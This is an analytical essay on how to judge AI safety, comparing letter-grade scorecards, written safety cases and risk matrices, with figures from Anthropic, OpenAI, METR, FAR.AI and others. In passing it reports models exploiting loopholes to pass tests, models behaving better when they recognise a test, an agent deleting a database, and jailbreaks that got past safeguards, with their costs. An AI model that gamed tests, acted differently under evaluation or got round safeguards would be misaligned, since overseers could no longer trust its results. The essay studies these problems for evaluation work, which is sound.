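OpenAI was still developing its framework for safety cases during training when it announced the framework in September 2026, so the announcement doesn't include a finished safety case, or a summary of one, for a committee to read.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks for something close to a safety case. Developers that sign the code submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office for each model the code covers. In the report, they have to justify their view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The regulator has no common grade for comparing these justifications.

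Jackson and colleagues point out that the code requires "state of the art" methods for estimating and modelling risk but doesn't define the term, and that experts don't agree on what it means. Presumably, one developer could submit a chain of probabilities and another a few pages of prose, and both could claim to comply.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. The second condition supports using written arguments, because connecting a model to a new system can make it more dangerous without changing its test scores. However, OpenAI applies the process mainly to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases,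 where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight.

### Length, comparison and motive

The obvious objection to a written argument is that few people will read it. The August Risk Report runs to 186 pages, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, summarizes it for people without time to read it. Journalists also looked for something short, and most coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Yet Anthropic had also disclosed that its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, which is a more concrete failure than a one-word change in a rating.

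Supporters can answer by putting a summary at the top of the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) opened with the conclusion that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe a numerical method, adapted from nuclear and aerospace engineering, that also ends in a summary, in the form of a risk report card.

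Many readers will read only the summary, which then works like a scorecard with phrases instead of letter grades. The summary would be more useful if it also included the condition most likely to overturn the conclusion. The hospital's summary could read, "Safe for booking appointments. Withdraw approval if the assistant gets any new tool." A manager could read that in seconds and act on it.

Written arguments are harder to compare than scores. If Model A comes with an argument about code review and Model B with one about booking appointments, a buyer can't tell which is better for a third use. The buyer could instead choose one claim, such as that the model is safe as a chatbot for teenagers, and ask for an argument for each model. The arguments could show that Model A needs much stronger protection against manipulation than Model B, perhaps with people reviewing conversations, and the buyer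 could compare the costs. But a security chief with dozens of models to approve can't commission two arguments for each request, so this is realistic only for a few important decisions.

Even one company's reports can be hard to compare over time. Between February and August, Anthropic changed the name of its sabotage category to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and updated its thresholds for automated AI research and new types of weapon. A reader who sees a different rating has to check whether the category or threshold changed too.

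Test results remain useful for comparison. In its proposals for US legislation, Anthropic (2026) would still have developers publish a summary of their tests for each major risk and a system card for each new model, as well as a risk report at least every six months.

The most troubling objection is that a developer can write an argument to reach the conclusion it wants. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the rating of "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared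 since.

METR could find these mistakes because Anthropic had set out its reasoning, which partly supports the case for written arguments. It also shows how much such arguments depend on a capable critic with enough access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

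The terms of these reviews vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers also saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether any of it mattered to the findings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

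This disagreement matters more if something has to happen when a model crosses the threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's new policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. A developer could keep the written argument and restore some of that discipline by stating in advance which claims must hold before a release, and who can stop the release if a reviewer finds that one of them doesn't.

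## Whether the tests behind a score capture the threat

A letter grade and a written argument can rest on the same test results, and both will mislead if the tests measure the wrong thing. The danger is greatest for an overall grade, because a reader who sees only the letter can't discount a poor test. Other formats leave room to deal with a poor test once it has been identified. A committee that assigns levels can order a better test, as OpenAI did when it suspected that Astra had seen the answers to ExploitBench. A publisher of separate results can put a warning beside a doubtful number, and the writer of a safety case can explain how much weight the number deserves.

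### Dangers that few tests cover

Some threats may have hardly any tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well common benchmarks cover the four risks in the EU's code of practice. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which leading developers use in their public reports. The largest, MMLU, has 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They had a language model compare each question with the code's lists of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

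| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted towards it | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3,396 | 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

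Judging by the paper's own figures, the benchmarks cover manipulation less well than Prandi and colleagues conclude. They counted every question about factual errors or social bias as a test of manipulation, and they treated a wrong answer to an MMLU exam question as a sign that a model makes things up. A model could do well on all of these questions and still be very good at deceiving people. The loss-of-control figure also overstates coverage, since most of those 844 questions test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

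The study leaves out specialist tests of dangerous abilities, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported results on biology tests from SecureBio. It also leaves out the confidential tests that developers commission from groups such as METR. Some developers do test for these dangers, but the study shows that a scorecard built from the most widely reported general benchmarks would contain plenty of numbers and almost no information about catastrophes.

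The Systemic Risk Index uses more specialised benchmarks, but Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that its coverage is uneven too. Manipulation is again the weak point. A human rater compared altered test items with the originals and judged that 96% of the loss-of-control items still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. These figures are rough because each area had only 24 items.

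A list of risks can leave out common harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mention in model cards on Hugging Face, the risks that researchers list in a large MIT repository, and 869 incidents from a public database that relies mostly on news reports. Language models did much of the sorting, with human checks.

| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' list | Share of incidents |
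|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers mostly wrote about bias and toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%). They had good reason to, since these two categories account for about half of recorded incidents. But fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The EU code's manipulation category might not cover such a scam, because it concerns campaigns against large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

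The incident shares are a poor guide to how much attention each risk deserves, since news reports tend to miss slow harms such as worsening jobs. The developers' column draws on 461,181 model cards, but only 14% of them had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the template blank. In many of the rest, the developer had copied the text from another card.

### A bare model, a guarded model or a product

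A result also depends on whether the testers evaluated a model with its safeguards off, the same model with them on, or a finished product connected to tools, accounts and company data.

A result for one of these is a poor guide to the others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that capability scores explain only about a tenth of the variation in how well safeguards resist attack.

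In biology, for example, some benchmarks test whether a model has dangerous knowledge. Scale AI's *Fortress* tests whether the model refuses to share it, using more than 1,010 expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. A scorecard that averaged a knowledge test with a refusal test would let stronger refusals offset more dangerous knowledge. That might be reasonable for assessing the risk from people who use the model through the developer's website, but it would badly understate the danger if someone stole the model and removed its safeguards.

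The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one that customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's specialists needed six hours to find a general way past the safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed this, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration. A scorecard could therefore report the institute's result for safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, or rely on OpenAI's claims about the ones it released.

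Tests of complete products are rarer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% use isolated exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and grades one reply. That format can show whether a chatbot refuses to write a scam email, but not whether an agent will delete a database halfway through a long job, as the agent at PocketOS did.

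### How models behave when tested

Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many public test questions. As Prandi and colleagues point out, OpenAI confirmed in its report on GPT-4 that the model's training data included material from two mathematics benchmarks. Safety tests are exposed to the same problem. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks they reviewed use a fixed set of items, and a model might learn to refuse those items but still comply with a new request for the same thing.

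Emmerson and colleagues' Systemic Risk Index gives some evidence on how much this matters, because it reports separate scores for the published items, the reworded ones and the simulated jobs. Higher scores indicate lower risk.

| Model | Published wording | Reworded | Simulated job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
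| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 |

Rewording the items had little effect on scores. None of the 18 models' scores changed by more than 3.5 points, and some improved. If the models had relied heavily on memorised wording, their scores should have dropped further, although a model could still recognise a familiar item by its gist.

The simulated job had a much larger effect. Scores fell for eleven models and rose for seven compared with the published wording. The falls may have occurred because a blunt harmful question looks like a test, and models behave better when they recognise one. If so, a safety score partly reflects how artificial the test looked.

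But the falls could have other causes, such as the pressure to finish the job. The published example also includes a standing instruction to work without ethical constraints, although the researchers had asked for scenarios with no rules of conduct. Some models may have been following that instruction. It is unclear why recognizing a test would make the Claude and GPT models safer in the simulated job, unless an elaborate scenario looks even more like a test to them. Researchers could settle this by running the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test.

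Developers can also improve a score without reducing the danger. If buyers sort models by one leaderboard, a developer has good reason to train against the kinds of prompt it uses. Even if the developer is honest, the model can end up better prepared for those prompts than for attacks by criminals. Prandi and colleagues cite research which found that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability rather than specific work on safety. In that case, a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

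Models also sometimes get a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, and one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often this happens. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A high rate casts doubt on a model's other results, because a model that exploits loopholes may pass a test of a skill it doesn't have.

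Test makers can respond by keeping some items secret or replacing them regularly. Scale AI has published 500 of its prompts and also uses a private set. But outsiders can't check secret items for mistakes, and new items make it harder to compare this month's score with last month's, as F5's index showed.

### From a test result to a harm

A regulator wants to know whether a model will lead to more attacks on hospitals. A benchmark replaces that question with a set of requests for help with hacking, and testers convert the model's replies into a percentage.

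Yu and colleagues call this a proxy of a proxy. They examined which risks each of the 210 benchmarks covers, how it measures them, and how it connects the measurement to the real world. Of these benchmarks, 81% use prepared prompts to test only for known problems, and 79% report a pass-or-fail rate as their only or main result. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. That makes it hard to estimate risk from the scores.

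The likelihood of harm depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Suppose two chatbots each handle 20 million conversations a year and comply with 5% of requests for help with fraud. One is a homework helper that gets one such request per million conversations, and the other is a general assistant that gets 50. The homework helper would assist with fraud about once a year, and the general assistant about 50 times.

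| | Fraud requests a year | Requests it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | 20 | 1 |
| General assistant | 1,000 | 50 |

An assistant can have the same score as another system but help with fraud 50 times as often. When Yu and colleagues combined benchmark results with estimates of how common harmful requests are, they found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in risk. They also roughly estimated the annual liability for a medium-sized platform at around $10,000. Such figures depend on several uncertain assumptions, but they give a manager more to act on than a failure rate does.

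Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as the minimum failure rate to expect in use, and adding a safety margin for whatever the test missed. The margin is sensible if a determined attacker might do better than the testers. But a benchmark full of hostile requests can overstate how often a model fails in everyday use, where such requests are rare.

Even a careful benchmark can leave out much of what is needed to assess a threat. Yu and colleagues examined AIR 2024, whose risk categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The most complete earlier benchmark included 71% of AIR 2024's detailed categories. But AIR 2024 tests single exchanges, and it reports figures such as an 89% refusal rate without a margin of error or an estimate of how often people make such requests.

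For weapons, estimating harm from a score is mostly guesswork. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data. The company reasonably uses the estimates to decide which scenarios deserve attention, but they would be a weak basis for ranking two models that score a few points apart.

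### Two scorecards, two answers about xAI

Two scorecards from 2026 show how much the choice of test matters. The Systemic Risk Index's worst-case view gives xAI 71.2 for cyber offence and OpenAI 67.9. A reader might conclude that xAI's models are slightly harder to misuse for hacking.

The AI Security Leaderboard, published by the nonprofit FAR.AI in July, is strong evidence to the contrary. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past a model's safeguards for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58 across all the areas tested and $24 for cyber. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

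FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and experts guided the other 500.

| Model | Successes among 1,000 random attacks | Successes among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
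| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These counts, from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), show why an average can mislead. About 94% of the random attacks on Grok failed to meet FAR.AI's standard, but an attacker needs only one that works and, at that rate, would find it after about 16 tries.

The Systemic Risk Index doesn't simulate that kind of persistence. Even its worst-case view covers only a handful of altered versions of each item, none adapted to get past a particular model's safeguards. Each company's score is also an average over several models. OpenAI's include GPT-5.6 Luna Pro and gpt-oss-120b, which FAR.AI didn't test, and xAI's include the older Grok 4.3.

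The two scorecards conflict less when comparing single models. GPT-5.6 Sol has a worst-case score of 65.4 across all four risk areas, and Grok 4.5 has 59.3. The cyber result that favours xAI is only a 3.3-point gap between two company averages.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.4 also shows that a model can do well on FAR.AI's test and still make mistakes. It gave a weak answer to at least one version of many items, but FAR.AI found no method that would reliably get past its safeguards across a whole risk area. The index may be more informative for a company worried about casual misuse by its staff, but FAR.AI's price is more useful to a government worried about organised criminals, because it bears directly on getting past the chatbot's safeguards, which is one step of an attack on a hospital.

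Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly, but Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. This criticism is fair, since an answer that repeats a textbook is less dangerous than one that supplies a step the attacker couldn't work out, and a single price doesn't distinguish between them. Shah also said that Google uses several layers of protection. But severity alone doesn't explain why the same attacks produced 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none on two of its competitors. Google would have to publish evidence about what the successful attacks obtained to show that the gap matters less than it seems.

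FAR.AI also warns that it tested a limited set of attacks, deliberately leaving some out, and that its prices measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools rather than what a criminal would pay. It adds that even if 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about three in 1,000, and that the price can collapse once somebody publishes a working method, because anyone can then copy it.

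### Checking scores against what happens later

Scorecard makers know that their tests are incomplete, but mainly reply that without scorecards, buyers and governments would have to rely on developers' claims. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, argues that people put enormous effort into measuring what models can do and almost none into measuring whether their safeguards work. He overstates the gap, since F5 and Scale AI both test safeguards, but outside testers still had good reason to compare the leading models on the same terms.

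A second reply is that others can correct a published test. Gray Swan's Nick Winter, quoted in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, says the field needs evidence that people can verify and challenge. The two results for xAI support him, because readers can see from the published details why they differ. Someone who dislikes the benchmarks in the Systemic Risk Index can also replace them and rerun the code. This argument is weaker for scorecards with secret formulas or tests.

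Using several tests helps too. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the worst models on Gray Swan's test of cheating, while Gemini 4 Argon was the best on a test of hidden malicious instructions, which succeeded against it only 2.3% of the time. These are different models, but a buyer who had seen only one result could easily have misjudged Google's products as a group.

None of this shows that a better score means less harm. Yu and colleagues recommend checking scores against real-world outcomes, but found few benchmarks that do this even roughly. One exception, MEDFAIR, links measures of fairness in medical imaging to established measures of clinical performance.

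For model scorecards, researchers could record each model's scores at release and then count confirmed incidents over the following year. They would have to adjust for how many people use each model. Suppose Model A, the invented model that scored 40 for manipulation, has 50 million users, and Model B, which scored 73, has 300 million. If criminals use Model A in six known frauds and Model B in twelve, Model B has more frauds in total but a lower rate, with four per 100 million users compared with 12 for Model A, as the manipulation scores would suggest.

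Good data on misuse would be hard to get. Developers can count only the misuse they detect, so a company with careful monitoring might appear to have the most dangerous model. Nobody can watch every copy of a model that people run on their own computers. An independent body could reduce these problems by setting one definition of an incident and requiring companies to report how they look for misuse.

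For frequent harms such as fraud, leaked data and agents that delete files, a year or two of such records might be enough to test the competing views. If models with higher overall grades had fewer incidents of every kind, the case for a single grade would be much stronger. If the manipulation score predicted fraud but the overall grade didn't, separate results would be more useful to buyers. If incidents depended mainly on which tools and accounts a company had connected to the model, a written argument about the particular product would be worth the extra effort.

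Researchers can't wait for biological attacks to find out whether a scorecard's biology score is right. They can only test some of the steps that lead to an attack, for instance in trials with novices. Even if a scorecard predicted fraud perfectly, that would not show that its biology score was right.

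## What is lost when results are combined

Good tests can still produce a misleading score. Someone has to decide how much each result counts, how to handle missing results and where one grade ends and the next begins. Those choices can change a grade even when the model's behaviour stays the same. The Systemic Risk Index, from the group EuroSafeAI, is a good example because readers can redo its calculations.

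### From 1,188 items to a B+

Anthropic's overall B+ is calculated from results on individual test items. The index tests a model on up to five altered versions of each of its 1,188 items. Four versions make light changes, such as rewording the item or adding a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer. The fifth is the simulated job.

In the worst-case view, an item's score is the lowest among these versions. Emmerson and colleagues then average the items, and their published figures are consistent with simple averages at every later step. Anthropic's score for weapons of mass destruction is 85.7, the average of 94.4 on HarmBench, which uses direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and 77.0 on SOSBench, which uses more specific ones. Averaging that with 73.3 for cyber offence, 75.4 for loss of control and 59.8 for manipulation gives 73.5, just inside the B+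 band.

Giving the four areas equal weight sounds neutral. But they contain different numbers of benchmarks, so some benchmarks count far more than others.

| Risk area | Benchmark results counted | Share of the overall score for each |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 2 | 12.5% |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 8.3% |
| Manipulation | 11 | 2.3% |

The only loss-of-control benchmark is a set of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against the people running it. It counts eleven times as much as each manipulation benchmark. That ratio seems to come from how many benchmarks the team chose for each area, not from a judgement that these questions are eleven times as informative.

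One manipulation benchmark tests a model twice on the same human-rights scenarios, first with instructions to defend individual liberty and then with instructions to defend state authority. The model loses points if its answers differ. Anthropic scored 75.4 and xAI 0.2, but this 75-point gap adds only 1.7 points to the difference between their overall scores. Their 15-point gap on the loss-of-control questions adds 3.8. A reader who sees only xAI's overall C+ can't tell that it includes an F−.

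The team also left three results out of the grades. One comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about weapons, on which a correct answer counts against the model. Anthropic scored 8.1, and including that result would lower its weapons score from 85.7 to 59.8, or from an A− to a C+. Leaving it out is defensible, since the index grades how models respond to harmful requests and WMDP tests what they know. But the decision affects Anthropic's weapons grade more than any plausible improvement in its models' refusals would.

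### The same average, a different worst case

The 18 models' worst-case scores are 14.8 to 36.6 points below their averages. The two most interesting models are Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The grades below are based on the index's bands.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 (A) | 73.22 (B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 (B) | 35.83 (D+) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 (B) | 50.28 (C) |
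| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.25 (B−) | 30.79 (D) |

Llama and Gemma have nearly the same average score, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 14 points. To see how this can happen, suppose a test has ten items in five versions each, and two models each give 15 harmful answers out of 50. The consistent model fails every version of three items and none of the other seven, while the erratic model fails at least one version of each item. Both average 70, but the consistent model has a worst-case score of 70 and the erratic one has 0.

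Llama's failures are more scattered than Gemma's. Each item has five versions, and if each model failed at random, both would have worst-case scores of about 20, though this estimate is rough because some items allow partial marks. Gemma's score of 50 suggests that its failures are mostly on the same items, while Llama more often handles one version of an item safely and fails another version of the same item.

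The right score depends on who will be using the model. If customers ask each question only once, the average is a fair summary and the two models are about equally safe. Gemma is the better choice against someone who wants a harmful answer and can keep rephrasing the request to get one.

The average also depends on how the versions are weighted. The index averages the four light changes and gives the simulated job as much weight as all four combined. Gemma did much worse in the simulated job (66.2) than on the light changes (78.5), while Llama scored about 72 on both. If all five versions counted equally, Gemma would average 76.1 and Llama 72.5, so they would no longer tie.

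Switching to the worst case changes the scores much more than the ranking, where no model moves more than two places. As with F5's monthly shifts, the switch matters most to a company that requires a fixed minimum score.

### Why the minimum has faults too

A worst-case score falls as testers add versions of each item, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of handling any version of an item safely, and each version is an independent trial. With one version, it scores 95. It scores 77 with five versions (0.95 to the fifth power), 60 with ten, and 36 with twenty. Real versions resemble one another, so real scores fall more slowly, but they still fall. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same number of versions and made them equally difficult.

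Taking the minimum also magnifies grading mistakes. Suppose a model answers everything safely but the grader wrongly fails 2% of its answers. Its average score is 98, but its worst-case score over five versions of each item is about 90, because one wrongly failed version fails the whole item. Wrongly passed answers don't balance this out. If a model fails three versions of an item, the grader would have to miss all three for the item to pass.

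This matters most for manipulation. The automated graders agreed with people less in this area than in any other, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 between two people. A human rater also checked eight reworded manipulation items and eight with a changed register, and found that only four of each still tested the original harm. A worst-case rule may select one of the versions that no longer does.

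On the loss-of-control questions, a low worst-case score could mean that a model reliably prefers power, or only that its answers change when the wording does. If each question has two options, a model that answered at random would average 50 but have a worst-case score of about 3. A preference for power and inconsistent answers call for different responses, and a quarter of the overall grade depends on this benchmark.

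### How much ability should count

The index's slider also raises the question of whether a capable model should get a lower score because it could do more damage. In the formula given earlier, s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, the user sets the weight w of general capability (c) relative to safety (s). The capability figure comes from an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models.

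Suppose a capable, careful model scores 80 on safety and 60 on capability, while a weaker, careless one scores 60 on safety and 20 on capability.

| Weight on capability (w) | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.29 | About 65 | About 65 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

The ranking reverses well before w reaches 0.5 because the formula works with ratios. The careful model's safety score is 1.33 times the careless model's (80 against 60), but the careless model's value for 100 − c is twice as high (80 against 40). The combined scores are equal when 1.33^(1−w) = 2^w, which gives a w of about 0.29. Above that, the careless model ranks higher because its lower capability affects the score more than the careful model's better behavior does.

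At a weight of 0, the score measures how safely the model responds to harmful requests in testing, which suits a company that will run a chatbot with its safeguards in place. A government worried about a stolen model would care more about the score at a weight of 1, which measures how little someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed completely.

A weight of 0.5 is harder to interpret. A dangerous model both can and will help with serious harm, so it makes sense to combine the two measures, but no data on actual harm show how to weight them. The slider is more useful for checking whether the ranking depends on the weight. The buyer has to decide which measure matters more if the order flips at a weight such as 0.29, but not if one model leads at every weight.

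The result also depends on how the capability index is scaled. If Artificial Analysis released a harder edition on which every model scored half as much, the careful model's capability would drop from 60 to 30 and the careless one's from 20 to 10. At a weight of 0.5, the careful model would then lead by 74.8 to 73.5, although neither model had changed. General capability is also an imperfect guide to danger. A small model trained specially on biology might score low on the general index and still be dangerous.

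### Band edges, gaps and false confidence

Grade bands exaggerate small differences near their edges, as Anthropic's grades showed earlier, and can also make two summaries of the same results look inconsistent. In the index's worst-case results, Anthropic's two models score 73.1 and 73.2, which would each be a B, but the company scores 73.5 and gets a B+. The company's score is higher than both models' scores, so it can't be a plain average of them, and the two summaries must combine the results slightly differently.

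Missing tests can distort a combined score more. The invented Model A scores 71.7, a B, with its 40 for manipulation included. If its developer never published that result and the scorecard averaged the rest, Model A would score 87.5, an A. Counting the missing result as zero would give it 58.3, a C+, and penalize a developer who hasn't run the test yet. With either method, readers could mistake a lack of evidence for a finding.

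A combined score can also look more certain than its parts. Suppose a model scores 70 in each of four areas. In three, the true score is probably within 3 points of the result, but in the fourth the test is poor and the margin is 15. If the errors are independent, the margin on the average is only about 4. The average is fairly precise but gives very little information about the fourth area, which could be biological weapons. The index's published tables show scores to one or two decimal places without any margin. xAI's lead over Z.ai, at 59.6 to 59.3, may not reflect a real difference.

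Levels such as "medium" and "high" are ordinal ratings, which give an order but not the distance between steps. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning, because the numbers are only labels. People still do it, and the result can depend on which numbers they assign.

Two models could be rated for danger on a five-step scale, one "very high" for biology and "very low" for cyber, the other "high" for biology and "medium" for cyber. Krisper lists several schemes in use for numbering such steps, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a doubling scheme of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

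| Model's ratings | Average on 1 to 5 | Average with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Very high and very low | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| High and medium | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The two schemes rank the models in opposite order of danger. If damage grows tenfold with each level, even the doubling scheme understates the top level. CORTEX has the same weakness, because it multiplies ratings of likelihood and impact.

### Cox on risk matrices

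Risk managers had this argument long before AI scorecards existed. A risk matrix is a grid with frequency along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a level, and an organisation deals with the highest levels first. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. He also showed that a matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order and is "worse than useless" for some sets of hazards.

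A four-cell grid is enough to show this. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A threat is rated high risk if both are high, low risk if both are low, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose that more severe threats are less frequent, with frequency equal to 0.75 minus severity. Here are four such threats, with risk calculated as frequency times severity.

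| Severity | Frequency | Level in the matrix | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Both "medium" threats carry less risk than either "low" one. The same is true all along this line, because every threat in a medium cell has a risk below 0.125 and every threat inside the low cell has a risk above it. An organisation that dealt with medium risks first would therefore get every comparison between a medium and a low threat wrong, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

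Threats from AI probably follow a similar pattern. Petty scams are common and mass-casualty attacks are extremely rare, so frequency tends to fall as severity rises. A matrix is least reliable under these conditions, although the relationship may not be linear and the reversal won't always occur.

Choosing the colours more carefully helps only up to a point. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three modest requirements from Cox's paper. Every risk in a red cell should be greater than every risk in a green one. A small increase in frequency and severity shouldn't move a threat straight from green to red. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. In a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets all three requirements. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell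 is red, and the remaining three cells are yellow.

The bottom row contains everything in the lowest third for frequency, including the most severe threats. In a consistent matrix, an unlikely catastrophe would have the same colour as an unlikely nuisance, because the catastrophe's cell covers a huge range of risks. A severity of 1 and a frequency of 0.3 give a risk of 0.3, while a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.01 give 0.007, and no single colour suits both. For biological weapons, such a matrix would hide the difference that a regulator most needs to see.

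Many organisations don't meet even these requirements. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the oil industry risk matrices it examined used colours inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

### Replies to Cox

One response to Cox is to check how often the problem arises with real data. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used Canadian data to test a matrix on twelve infections transmissible by blood transfusion. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held. The matrix still ordered the actual infections correctly, since every infection it rated medium had a higher calculated risk than any it rated low.

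Vatanpour and colleagues found smaller risks rated above larger ones only after adding invented infections that fitted the general pattern. Two of these had calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50 and were rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of at least 3 was rated low. Resolution was poor even without the invented cases, since the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to start a discussion but not to make the decision.

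This is reassuring about how often a matrix goes wrong, but it is one small set of data. Blood safety also has measured frequencies, which AI safety mostly lacks. The researchers could tell that the matrix was right because they could calculate the risks without it.

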